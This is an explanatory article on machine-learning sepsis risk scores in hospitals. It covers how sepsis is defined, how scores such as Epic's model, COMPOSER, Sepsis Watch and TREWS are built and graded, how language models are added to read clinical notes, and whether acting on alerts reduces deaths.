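# Machine-learning risk scores for sepsis: how hospitals flag patients and whether acting on the flag helps

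## What sepsis is and how a sepsis score is judged

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's dysregulated response to an infection. It can kill within days, its early signs resemble those of much milder illness, and most hospitals can provide the basic treatment (antibiotics, fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure). Hospitals therefore want to catch it early, and many now run software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from the electronic health record (EHR) and alerts staff when the score reaches a set threshold.

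Researchers disagree about whether alerts from sepsis risk scores help patients, partly because they define sepsis differently and judge the scores by different measures.

### From infection to organ failure

Most infections provoke a contained response in which the tissue swells, white blood cells arrive, and the patient runs a fever and recovers. In sepsis the response spreads through the body and causes damage itself. Blood vessels widen and leak, so blood pressure falls. Blood clots abnormally. Tissues get too little oxygen or cannot use what they get, and lactate, a product of metabolism under stress, builds up in the blood. The kidneys, lungs, liver and brain may then begin to fail, even if the infection never reached them. Much of the biology is still unsettled. Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016), in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*,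 describe inflammatory and anti-inflammatory reactions that both start early, and organs that fail badly while few of their cells die.

In the United States, sepsis contributes to at least 1.7 million adult hospitalizations and 350,000 deaths a year, according to *Sepsis Program Activities in Acute Care Hospitals*, a report from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Worldwide figures are less certain. *Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2021* (GBD 2021 Global Sepsis Collaborators, 2025) estimated 166 million cases and 21.4 million deaths in 2021, or 31.5% of all deaths. The earlier estimate, for 2017, was 49 million cases and 11 million deaths, and *Recent advances in early screening and diagnosis of sepsis* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) still cites it. For the newer estimate, the collaborators widened their definition to include more patients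 whose records show infection and organ failure but don't mention sepsis. COVID-19 accounts for much of the rise in deaths but less of the rise in cases, since the new method already gives 128 million cases for 2019, before the pandemic.

No laboratory test can establish whether a patient has sepsis. Singer and colleagues report that only 30% to 40% of sepsis cases have a positive blood culture. A positive culture does not prove sepsis either, because a patient can have bacteria in the blood without failing organs. Lactate also rises for reasons other than sepsis. Procalcitonin, a blood marker of bacterial infection, does not rise markedly in viral or fungal sepsis, according to Zhou and colleagues. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which writes international treatment guidelines, tells clinicians not to rule sepsis in or out on any single test.

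No test can determine whether a patient had sepsis, so the diagnosis depends on clinical judgment. This is a problem for software developers, who need thousands of past patients labeled "sepsis" or "not sepsis". They have to pick a written definition and treat the labels it produces as correct.

### The definitions in use

A 1991 consensus conference defined sepsis as infection plus the systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS). A patient has SIRS with at least two of these four signs:

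- temperature above 38°C or below 36°C
- heart rate above 90 beats a minute
- more than 20 breaths a minute, or low carbon dioxide in the blood
- a white blood cell count that is abnormally high or low, or more than 10% immature cells

Sepsis with organ dysfunction was called "severe sepsis". But many hospital patients meet the SIRS criteria, including some who never develop an infection. The criteria also miss some very sick patients. Singer and colleagues cite data from intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand, where one in eight patients with infection and new organ failure met fewer than two SIRS criteria.

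Sepsis-3, which replaced them in 2016, defines sepsis by organ failure instead of inflammation. Under Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if they have a suspected infection and their Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score has risen by at least 2 points. SOFA gives 0 to 4 points to each of six systems: lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. For example, a platelet count below 100,000 per microliter adds 2 points, as does a creatinine level (a measure of kidney function) of 2.0 to 3.4 mg/dL. A patient can therefore qualify with one clearly impaired organ or two slightly impaired ones. Among hospital patients with suspected infection, about 10% of those who reach 2 points die. In septic shock, the most severe form, a patient needs drugs to maintain blood pressure and still has raised lactate after adequate fluids. More than 40% of these patients die in hospital.

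"Suspected infection" is hard to identify in hospital databases, so researchers infer it from a culture followed by antibiotics within 72 hours, or antibiotics followed by a culture within 24 hours. Under that rule, a patient whose doctors never suspected infection cannot count as a case, however sick. Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Progress in sepsis prediction models* that the lack of an objective, uniform standard makes the label used to train and compare models less clear. The SOFA score has also changed. Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) explain in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* that the 2025 update keeps the six organ systems but changes several cut-offs and accepts a pulse-oximeter reading in place of an arterial blood sample. Studies that use the update may count somewhat different patients from those in older work.

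SEP-1, the Medicare quality measure for sepsis care in the United States, still uses terminology that Sepsis-3 abandoned. It covers severe sepsis, which requires SIRS criteria and organ dysfunction, and septic shock. A hospital may therefore report its care under SEP-1 while running software trained on the Sepsis-3 definition.

The other is the CDC's Adult Sepsis Event, designed for counting cases afterwards. According to the reference site Medical Algorithms, it requires a blood culture, at least four days of antibiotics starting within two days of the culture, and dysfunction in at least one organ in the same window. It can't be used at the bedside because the four days have to pass first, but it is useful for counting cases consistently. CDC's *Hospital Toolkit for Adult Sepsis Surveillance* explains that sepsis had appeared to grow more common and less deadly in billing codes. Greater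 awareness and higher payment for sepsis codes could produce that pattern without any change in patients. When researchers applied a definition based on clinical data to more than 400 hospitals, both incidence and outcomes were flat from 2009 to 2014.

A score's measured accuracy depends on which definition of sepsis is used, and the definitions produce very different case counts. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three definitions to the same 198,494 visits at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. They counted 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3 (2.9% of visits), 3,881 under the Adult Sepsis Event (2.0%) and 2,366 under SEP-1 (1.2%).

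### Bedside scores before machine learning

Nurses and doctors scored patients by hand, or with simple rules in the EHR, well before anyone trained a model to do it. A machine-learning product has to beat these scores.

| Score | What it counts | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| SIRS | Temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, white blood cells | 2 of 4 signs |
| qSOFA ("quick SOFA") | Breathing rate of 22 or more, altered mental state, systolic blood pressure of 100 or less | 2 of 3 signs |
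| NEWS2 (National Early Warning Score 2) | Breathing rate, oxygen saturation, need for extra oxygen, temperature, systolic blood pressure, heart rate, consciousness | 5 points, or 3 on one item, for moderate risk; 7 for high |
| MEWS (Modified Early Warning Score) | Systolic blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, consciousness | 5 points for moderate risk; 7 for high |

NEWS2, the current version of NEWS, and MEWS identify patients who are deteriorating from any cause, and neither score includes infection as an input. Sepsis-3 introduced qSOFA, a check that needs no blood test, to find infected patients who are likely to die or have a long stay in intensive care. qSOFA misses too many patients early on to work well as a screening tool, and the Surviving Sepsis Campaign now recommends NEWS, NEWS2, MEWS or SIRS over it.

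### The sepsis bundle

Once staff suspect sepsis, they are expected to work through a bundle of timed actions:

- measure lactate, and repeat the test if the first result is high
- draw blood cultures, ideally before the first antibiotic dose
- give broad-spectrum antibiotics, within one hour or three depending on the likelihood of sepsis and the presence of shock
- if blood pressure is low or tissues are short of blood flow, infuse at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, which is about two liters for a 70 kg adult
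- if pressure stays low, start vasopressors (drugs that tighten the blood vessels), with an initial target of 65 mm Hg for mean arterial pressure

CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, lists much the same elements in SEP-1 and adds a reassessment of the patient. Under the early 2018 version of the *Specifications Manual for National Hospital Inpatient Quality Measures*, a patient counted as a success only after receiving every required item. The first lactate test, the cultures and the antibiotics were all due within three hours.

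False alarms matter because they can lead clinicians to start the bundle in patients who don't need it. A needless lactate test does little harm, but two liters of fluid can harm a patient with a failing heart, and antibiotics don't help someone without an infection.

### Grading a score on 10,000 visits

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 visits and 3% of them involve sepsis, so 300 visits are with sepsis and 9,700 are without. The hospital's score has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

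Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the score flags. Here it flags 240 of the 300 and misses 60. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom the score does not flag. Of the 9,700 patients without sepsis, it does not flag 8,730 and flags the other 970.

Staff see 1,210 flagged patients, of whom 240 have sepsis. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who turn out to have sepsis, is 240 divided by 1,210, or about 20%. Its inverse is the number needed to evaluate, which means staff must assess about five flagged patients to find one true case. Even with a specificity of 90%, the score produces about four false flags for every true one, because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 32 to 1.

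All of these figures are for one threshold. Lowering it would catch more of the 300 patients with sepsis but also flag more of the 9,700 without it. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. In the example, there are 300 × 9,700, or 2.91 million, ways to pair a patient with sepsis with one without, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the patient with sepsis has the higher score, again counting ties as half.

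Now let sepsis become rarer or more common while each kind of patient keeps scoring as before. With p for the share of visits that involve sepsis,

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

| Share of the 10,000 visits with sepsis | True flags | False flags | PPV | Number needed to evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 47% | 2.1 |
| 3% | 240 | 970 | 20% | 5.0 |
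| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7.5% | 13.4 |

The AUROC is identical in all three rows. At 1% prevalence there are fewer pairs to rank (990,000), but the score ranks the same share correctly. PPV falls because it counts flagged patients from both groups, and the group without sepsis has grown.

Real data show the same split. The model that Dutta and colleagues tested had a higher AUROC under SEP-1 than under Sepsis-3 (0.94 versus 0.89). But at the thresholds that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, its PPV was lower under SEP-1 (6.8% versus 11.4%) because SEP-1 cases were scarcer. Under Sepsis-3, staff would have had to evaluate 8.7 flagged visits for each true case, at a sensitivity of 82.4%.

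An AUROC can also make a score look better than it is when many patients are easy to classify. More than two-thirds of the visits in that study were emergency patients who went home, and a model can easily rank most of them low. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who are harder to classify, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. The AUROC also depends on whether it is calculated over visits or over individual scores. The worked example counts each visit once, using its highest score, but this model produced a new score every 15 minutes. When the researchers graded every score on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.84.

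Zhou and colleagues report a cohort of more than 221,000 patients in which NEWS2 did best overall among the four bedside scores in the earlier table, with a sensitivity of 73.1%, a specificity of 81.6% and an AUROC of 0.77. If those rates held in the 10,000 visits, NEWS2 would flag about 219 true cases and 1,785 false ones, for a PPV of 11%. The hypothetical 80/90 score is clearly better, but four-fifths of its flags are still wrong.

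Calibration, a separate property, is the agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency. If a well-calibrated score gives 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them turn out to have sepsis. AUROC cannot detect poor calibration because it depends only on rank order. Halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated score would make each one half what it should be but leave the AUROC unchanged. Some products' scores are not literal probabilities. The Mass General Brigham model gave scores from 0 to 100, but a 60 did not mean a 60% risk. Its best-balanced threshold under Sepsis-3 was 9, which should not be assumed to mean a 9% risk.

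There are roughly three views on what these scores achieve. The first is that alerts save lives by getting antibiotics and fluids to septic patients sooner. The second is that the scores most hospitals installed perform poorly, missing many cases and raising many false alarms. The third is that faster detection leads to more treatment, with little proven benefit to patients.

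## How a score is built and turned into an alert

All of the products in this dispute use data from the patient's electronic record. They differ in which data they take from it, how often they recalculate the score and whom they alert.

### One patient, from triage to treatment

A hypothetical 68-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department at 2 p.m. with a cough and some confusion. The triage nurse enters a temperature of 38.4°C, a heart rate of 112, a breathing rate of 24 and a blood pressure of 104/60. Her record already lists her age, her diabetes and a hospital stay last spring. Sepsis models commonly use data like these and laboratory results, and many also use medications and orders.

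At 2:15 she has no blood results yet. Some models fill such gaps with the last known value or an average, while others give no score until certain tests are back. Epic, a major supplier of hospital EHR software, advises hospitals to disregard first-hour scores from version 2 of its sepsis model unless a complete blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed that advice at four US health systems and had to exclude between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases. Those patients met the definition of sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count, so the model had not produced a reliable score for them before sepsis began.

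Suppose the laboratory reports a high white cell count and a creatinine of 2.1 mg/dL at 3:05. Epic's model recalculates every 15 minutes, so the 3:15 score reflects both results. If the score rises from 6 to 22 and the hospital has set its threshold at 15, the software raises an alert.

The developers of COMPOSER, a model from the University of California San Diego, chose the alert threshold that gave 80% sensitivity on their training patients, which was 0.561 in intensive care and 0.414 in the emergency department. In their tests, they silenced the model for six hours after each alert, because a patient whose score stayed high would otherwise set off a new one at every recalculation.

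Hospitals differ in how the alert reaches staff. COMPOSER's score goes into the patient's chart, and a high score opens a pop-up message for the nurse. Duke University Hospital instead has a rapid-response nurse monitor its model, Sepsis Watch, because earlier alerts there had worn out frontline staff without improving outcomes. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) describe the process in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. The nurse, who helps with deteriorating patients anywhere in the hospital, checks a list of emergency patients on a tablet or phone. Black cards mark patients who already meet the sepsis criteria, and red cards mark those at high risk. The nurse phones the emergency physician about each of these patients.

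At Duke, a patient goes onto the treatment list only after the attending physician has reviewed the case and confirmed it. In the example, the physician examines the woman, suspects pneumonia, and at 3:40 orders lactate, blood cultures and antibiotics. The application then tracks which parts of the sepsis bundle are still due at three and six hours. Duke wanted this tracking as much as the early warning, because its patients had often received the first items in the bundle and missed the later ones.

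### How developers label past patients

Developers label their training records with a program they write to apply one of the written definitions of sepsis and date its onset. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes the COMPOSER team's rule, a version of Sepsis-3. The rule required a blood culture, at least three consecutive days of new intravenous antibiotics, and a rise in the SOFA score between 48 hours before the suspected infection and 24 hours after it.

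The team then cut each stay into hourly snapshots and marked the ones that came shortly before onset. Training adjusts the model until its scores separate the marked snapshots from the rest.

Two of the three requirements are records of what clinicians did. Suppose a second woman arrives with the same vital signs and creatinine, but her doctor blames dehydration and never orders a culture. The program labels her "not sepsis" even if she had sepsis, whether or not she survived. The training data now contain two nearly identical patients with opposite labels because only one doctor suspected infection. A model trained on such labels predicts a mixture of illness and clinical behavior.

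Small choices in the rule also matter. Wong and colleagues required two doses of antibiotics, while the COMPOSER team required three days. Wong's team also dated sepsis from when the patient first met the full Sepsis-3 definition, and the COMPOSER team dated it from the first suspicion of infection. For the first woman, whose creatinine was high before anyone ordered a culture, the two times would be close. For a patient whose organs fail a day after the first antibiotic dose, they would be many hours apart, and an alert between them would count as early under Wong's rule and late under COMPOSER's.

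Duke wrote its own sepsis criteria, in line with SEP-1. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* reports that more than 20% of adults admitted through Duke's emergency department develop sepsis by that definition. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found that 10% of patients admitted from the emergency department met the Sepsis-3 criteria. Duke's patients may be sicker, but the choice of definition probably explains part of the gap.

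Having clinicians read the charts is slower but avoids some of these problems. The developers of Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore used automated labels for training and clinicians' judgments for testing. Those clinicians could still work only from what the treating staff had tested and written down.

Labels can also shift once a model is in use. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders count toward labeling the patient as a sepsis case, which the model then appears to have predicted. Wong and colleagues checked for this effect and found that sepsis rates did not change after hospitals switched from version 1 to version 2 of Epic's model. This is only partly reassuring, because version 1 had already been sending alerts at all four hospitals.

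### Epic's two models

Epic released version 1 in 2018 as a penalized logistic regression. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is an input, such as heart rate, and each b is its coefficient. A total of −3 gives a risk of 4.7%, −2 gives 11.9% and 0 gives 50%. "Penalized" means that training adds a penalty for large coefficients. This shrinks the coefficients of weak predictors toward zero and makes the model less likely to fit quirks of the training data. The coefficients in version 1 were fixed, so a heart rate of 112 added the same amount to the total in every hospital.

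Version 2, released in 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree sorts patients with yes-or-no questions (is the heart rate above 100? is creatinine above 1.5?) and assigns a number to each final group. One small tree predicts poorly, so boosting adds a second tree to correct the first one's errors, then a third to correct the errors that remain, often for hundreds of rounds. The sum of the trees' numbers replaces z in the formula above. Trees can treat a heart rate of 112 differently depending on whether the patient has a fever, which logistic regression can do only if someone adds the combination as a separate input.

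Tree-based models also work well with missing measurements. In most software for building them, each question has a default branch for patients who lack the measurement, and training determines which branch that is. Mass General Brigham left missing values blank except for oxygen delivery, where it assumed that a patient with no entry was breathing room air.

The other major change is local training. Epic developed version 2 on data from three health systems and fixed its structure, inputs and settings. Each new customer can then fit the model to its own patients. Dutta and colleagues matched Epic's inputs to Mass General Brigham's records and trained the model on about 250,000 visits from the first five months of 2023. Two hospitals running version 2 may therefore have different models. In August 2025, according to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 health care organizations were still using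 version 1, which had performed poorly in several outside tests.

### When the treatment is one of the inputs

Version 1 used antibiotics as a predictor. This improves a model's apparent accuracy because patients on antibiotics are far more likely to have an infection, but it also means the score can reflect a doctor's earlier decision to prescribe them.

Suppose a logistic model gives the woman a total of −3 just before 3:40, for a risk of 4.7%, and its coefficient for an antibiotic order is 1.5. (The total and the coefficient are invented.) When the doctor places the order, the total rises to −1.5 and the risk to 18.2%, although the woman's condition has not changed. If the threshold is 10%, staff now get an alert to consider sepsis in a patient they have just started treating for it. Training tends to make that coefficient large because antibiotics are also part of the label.

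Such an alert can count as an early catch if researchers date sepsis from the later moment when the patient's organs meet the SOFA criterion. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) raised this concern about Epic's model after an evaluation in 77,000 hospitalized adults, noting that some of the data the model uses become available only once clinicians suspect sepsis.

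Removing antibiotics from the inputs does not fully solve the problem. Doctors order a lactate test when they are worried, so the existence of a result is informative, whatever its value. Procedures and requests for a specialist can also reflect that worry.

Duke's team deliberately included antibiotic doses and lactate measurements among the inputs to Sepsis Watch. In earlier work, the team had found that recording whether a test or drug was given in a particular hour improved the model's performance. Such inputs are easier to defend at Duke than in a product that promises only early warning, because a flag that arrives after the first antibiotic dose can still help a nurse make sure that the patient gets the repeat lactate test and the fluids. That flag should not count as early detection, though, and a high AUROC cannot show whether a hospital is getting early detection or help with treatment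 already under way.

### How COMPOSER declines to score a patient

COMPOSER's developers tried to keep the model from relying on clinicians' habits. The 2021 version used 40 variables: 34 vital signs and laboratory results that change during a stay, and six background facts such as age and type of intensive care unit. The software grouped measurements by hour and kept each value until a new one arrived. If a test had never been done, the software filled in the average.

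A held value goes stale, so the network shrinks each one according to its age:

weight = 2 × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−α²δ/24)))

Here δ is the number of hours since the measurement, and α is a setting that training adjusts for each variable. With α at its starting value of 1, a fresh result has a weight of 1, a day-old result 0.54 and a three-day-old result 0.09. The inputs are scaled so that zero is the average, and an old result therefore fades toward the average patient's. The network gets no direct information about how often staff measured something. Sicker patients have more tests, but some hospitals also test more than others, so a model that relied on testing frequency might fail when moved to another hospital.

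Before COMPOSER scores a patient, it checks whether the patient resembles those in its training data. The method is called conformal prediction. One layer of the network condenses the patient's data into 40 numbers. The software compares these with two reference sets of past examples, one septic and one non-septic, and measures how unlike the rest of the set the new patient is. It then calculates

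p = (number of reference examples at least as unusual as the patient) / (number of reference examples)

If the septic set has 1,000 examples and 30 are at least as unusual as the patient, her p-value is 0.03. She gets a risk score if her p-value for either set is above 0.05. If neither is, the result is "indeterminate", which can happen because of a typing error, a rare condition or too many missing tests.

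In the team's tests, the check rejected 25% to 28% of non-septic hours in intensive care but 12% to 14% of the hours close to sepsis. It rejected fewer of both in the emergency department. If the check rejected every hour close to sepsis for a septic patient, the case would be missed entirely. This happened to a median of 1.1% of septic patients across the groups tested.

The size of the check's benefit is less clear. Shashikumar and colleagues report that COMPOSER produced 78% to 86% fewer false alarms at an outside hospital than a plain neural network with the same inputs. Yet PPV in intensive care was almost the same, at 24.3% with COMPOSER and 23.0% with the plain network. Unless the two figures count alarms differently, a drop that large in false alarms means that true alarms fell almost as much. The developers also acknowledge that it isn't obvious what staff should do with an indeterminate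 result. A nurse could easily mistake it for a low score.

### Sepsis Watch, TREWS and ImmunoScore

Sepsis Watch estimates values between measurements using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a range of plausible curves through each patient's scattered readings. Every hour, the software draws values from those curves and feeds them, along with fixed facts such as age and existing illnesses, to a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of the stay. The team trained the network on 42,000 hospital stays to predict whether a patient would meet Duke's sepsis criteria within four hours. A separate set of rules checks every five minutes for patients who already meet those criteria.

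TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, has the longest published list of inputs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a commercial version from Bayesian Health in April 2026. According to the clearance summary (FDA, 2026), the software uses 115 core inputs, including the complaint that brought the patient in, past illnesses, laboratory results, medications, procedures and requests for specialists. It monitors adults throughout their stay, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis, and shows staff which factors may have contributed to a flag. The company tested how the scores held up when inputs were missing or slightly wrong. The summary describes the method only as a "machine learning algorithm", so readers cannot tell from it whether TREWS works more like Epic's trees or COMPOSER's network.

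Sepsis ImmunoScore has a narrower purpose. It is meant to help staff judge how worried to be about a patient already suspected of having an infection. It produces a result only after a clinician has ordered a blood culture, so it cannot find cases that nobody has suspected. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* (Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, 2024) describes the model as a random forest, which averages many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of patients. It uses up to 22 inputs. Twelve are mandatory, including procalcitonin and C-reactive protein, two blood markers that many patients with suspected infection would not otherwise have measured. The software estimates missing values among the other ten. It uses the worst reading of each vital sign from the past six hours, such as the lowest blood pressure, and the latest result of each laboratory test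 from the past 24 hours.

Its developers also adjusted the output to match the share of training patients who had sepsis. The score is therefore meant as a probability, unlike the scores from Epic's version 2. The software then places the patient in a low, medium, high or very high band. It does not send alerts, according to Fierce Biotech's *Prenosis nabs de novo nod for AI-powered sepsis risk tool*, so a clinician has to look up the result.

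| Model | Method | When it scores | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic version 1 | Penalized logistic regression, fixed coefficients | Every 15 minutes | 0 to 100 |
| Epic version 2 | Gradient-boosted trees, trained locally | Every 15 minutes | 0 to 100 |
| TREWS (Bayesian Health) | Machine learning, type not stated | Within an hour of new data | "Sepsis Risk High" flag |
| COMPOSER | Neural network with a check for unfamiliar patients | Hourly | 0 to 1, or "indeterminate" |
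| Sepsis Watch | Gaussian process and recurrent neural network | Hourly | 0 to 1, shown as a list |
| Sepsis ImmunoScore | Random forest | Once, after a blood culture order | Probability and one of four bands |

### Language models that read the notes

None of these designs uses doctors' notes, which contain much of the reasoning about a patient. A raised heart rate and high lactate could mean sepsis, but a note that mentions heavy bleeding suggests another cause. The COMPOSER team has added a large language model, a program that is trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions about a document.

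*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes COMPOSER-LLM, which adds a language model to COMPOSER. A COMPOSER score above 0.75 still triggers an alert. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, where false alarms are common, the system pulls relevant passages from the notes and asks the language model whether signs such as fever or confusion are present. It asks about each sign three times and takes the majority answer. A separate calculator uses the answers to rank severe sepsis alongside 18 conditions that can resemble it. In this range, staff get an alert only if severe sepsis ranks in the top five and the language model has found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

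In this system, the language model is used for reading, and the calculator makes the diagnosis. When the team also tried asking the model directly whether the patient had sepsis, sensitivity on past records was 34.4%, compared with 72.1% for the full system.

In May and June 2024 the researchers ran COMPOSER-LLM in two emergency departments without showing staff the alerts. Over 754 visits, its PPV was 58.2%, compared with 25.1% for COMPOSER alone, and both had a sensitivity of 70.8%. Part of the gain in PPV comes from the scoring rule. An alert for a septic patient counted as correct if severe sepsis appeared anywhere in the top five, but an alert for a non-septic patient counted as false only if severe sepsis ranked first. A simpler version, which estimated only the likelihood of sepsis and ranked nothing, reached a PPV of 36.3%. That is probably a fairer estimate of what reading the notes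 adds. The sensitivities are likely too high as well, because the study included only patients whose COMPOSER score had passed 0.5 at some point and so did not count septic patients who never reached it as misses.

The language model can be small. Shashikumar and Nemati, in *A Prospective Comparison of Large Language Models for Early Prediction of Sepsis*, tested the simpler version with two open models on the same 754 visits. Llama-3 8B had a sensitivity of 68.7% and a PPV of 36.6%. Mixtral 8x7B, which is about six times larger and cost more than four times as much per hour to run, had a sensitivity of 70.5% and a PPV of 36.3%.

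In one sample answer, Mixtral marked low blood pressure and rapid heart rate as absent, then listed both as evidence of organ dysfunction. Llama identified no organ dysfunction in the same patient. The calculator's settings are also odd, giving a septic patient a 90% chance of a positive blood culture, when the true share is 30% to 40%, and only a 5% chance of low blood pressure. Its output is best treated as another score, not a literal probability of disease.

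A larger study suggests how often language models miss symptoms recorded in patients' notes. In *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models*, Pak, Kanjilal and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract symptoms from the admission notes of patients with possible infection. Compared with a physician's reading, the model had an accuracy of 99.3% but a sensitivity of 69.7%, according to CIDRAP's *Study highlights potential use of artificial intelligence to aid in sepsis diagnosis*. It missed about three in ten of the symptoms present, but its accuracy was still high because most symptoms are absent from most notes. The models in the San Diego studies are more than two years old, and newer ones may perform better.

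San Diego's two emergency departments switched from COMPOSER to COMPOSER-LLM for live alerts in August 2024. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, compares the 20 months before the switch with the eight months after. The share of alerts that clinicians answered with "no infection suspected" fell from 25–30% to 18–22%. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 to 112 minutes, but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison was not randomized, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed to either result. The abstract also reports 2,539 alerts before the switch and 1,978 after it. If those counts are complete, the monthly average nearly doubled, from about 127 alerts to 247.

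## The case that alerts save lives

Two groups that build sepsis models, one at Johns Hopkins University and one at the University of California San Diego, have published evidence that fewer patients die when staff act on the alerts. The computer scientist Suchi Saria led the work on the Johns Hopkins model, TREWS, and the San Diego team built COMPOSER. Both groups have money at stake. Saria founded Bayesian Health, which sells TREWS and in which Johns Hopkins owns equity, and two of COMPOSER's developers co-founded the company Healcisio.

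In Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent*, Saria says that untreated sepsis gets out of control within hours, and that she lost a nephew whose doctors did not suspect it until he was in late septic shock. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) write in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* that emergency physicians may be looking after 15 to 20 patients at once, and the warning signs are scattered through the record. Software can check every patient whenever new data arrive. Older alerts did that too, but their SIRS-based rules flagged so many patients that staff learned to ignore the warnings. Supporters argue that doctors would take alerts from a more selective model seriously and start treatment sooner, and that fewer patients would die.

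### TREWS at five hospitals

Johns Hopkins switched on TREWS at two academic and three community hospitals between April 2018 and May 2019. The alert is an icon that appears beside the patient's name without interrupting anyone. A clinician who clicks on it sees the reasons for the flag and records whether the patient has sepsis. At one of the community hospitals, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met two SIRS criteria and one criterion for organ dysfunction.

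Saria and her colleagues published three papers on the system in 2022. The figure usually cited for them, more than 760,000 patient encounters, appears in an announcement by Bayesian Health. The company counted 764,707 encounters, 17,538 of them with sepsis. The results on antibiotics and deaths are based on far fewer patients.

The adoption study covered 469,419 encounters. TREWS flagged 31,591 of them (6.7%), including 82% of those the researchers later classified as sepsis. Clinicians recorded an assessment of 89% of the flagged patients, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours, which are high response rates for a hospital alert. They agreed that the patient had sepsis in 38% of the cases they evaluated. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a viewpoint from October 2026, gives much of the credit for TREWS's results to its developers' early work with nurses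 and intensive care doctors. It acknowledges that TREWS and Epic's model also differ in their training data and in what they predict.

The team measured time to antibiotics in 3,775 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within 24 hours of it. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the median time from alert to antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter (95% confidence interval 1.66 to 2.00) than when clinicians dismissed the alert or did not answer it in time. Some of that gap arises because the researchers grouped patients partly by the clinician's verdict, and doctors usually order antibiotics right after confirming sepsis but not right after dismissing it. When the team compared patients whose alerts clinicians either confirmed or dismissed within three hours with those whose alerts went unanswered in that time, the difference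 was 1.12 hours (0.87 to 1.30).

The mortality result comes from 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS flagged before they received antibiotics. Clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours for 4,220 of them. After adjustment for how patients presented and how sick they were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in this group than in the other 2,657 patients (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7% (9.4% to 27.0%). These figures imply adjusted death rates of about 14% with prompt confirmation and 18% without it. If prompt confirmation caused the whole difference, it would prevent about one death for every 30 patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed.

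Both groups, however, were in hospitals running TREWS. The study compared alerts that doctors quickly agreed with to alerts that they didn't, so it cannot show how many deaths a hospital would avoid by installing the software. Scientific American's headline that the algorithm "cut deaths" claims more than this design can support. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review from August 2026, also notes that nobody randomized the clinicians' responses.

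### Which patients get a quick confirmation

The adoption study suggests that the two groups differed from the start. Among patients with sepsis, clinicians were more likely to dismiss the alert if the patient lacked the typical symptoms or was severely ill in other ways. They also dismissed more alerts in the evening and at night, and responded more slowly when their unit had received many alerts in the past day. The group without prompt confirmation therefore probably included more patients who had a confusing illness or arrived at a bad time, and such patients might do worse under any system.

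The Johns Hopkins team adjusted for laboratory results, vital signs, severity, age and existing illnesses. The COMPOSER developers Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022) argued in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls* that this was inadequate. A doctor who already suspects sepsis, they wrote, will both confirm an alert quickly and treat quickly, so the alert gets credit for care the patient would have received anyway.

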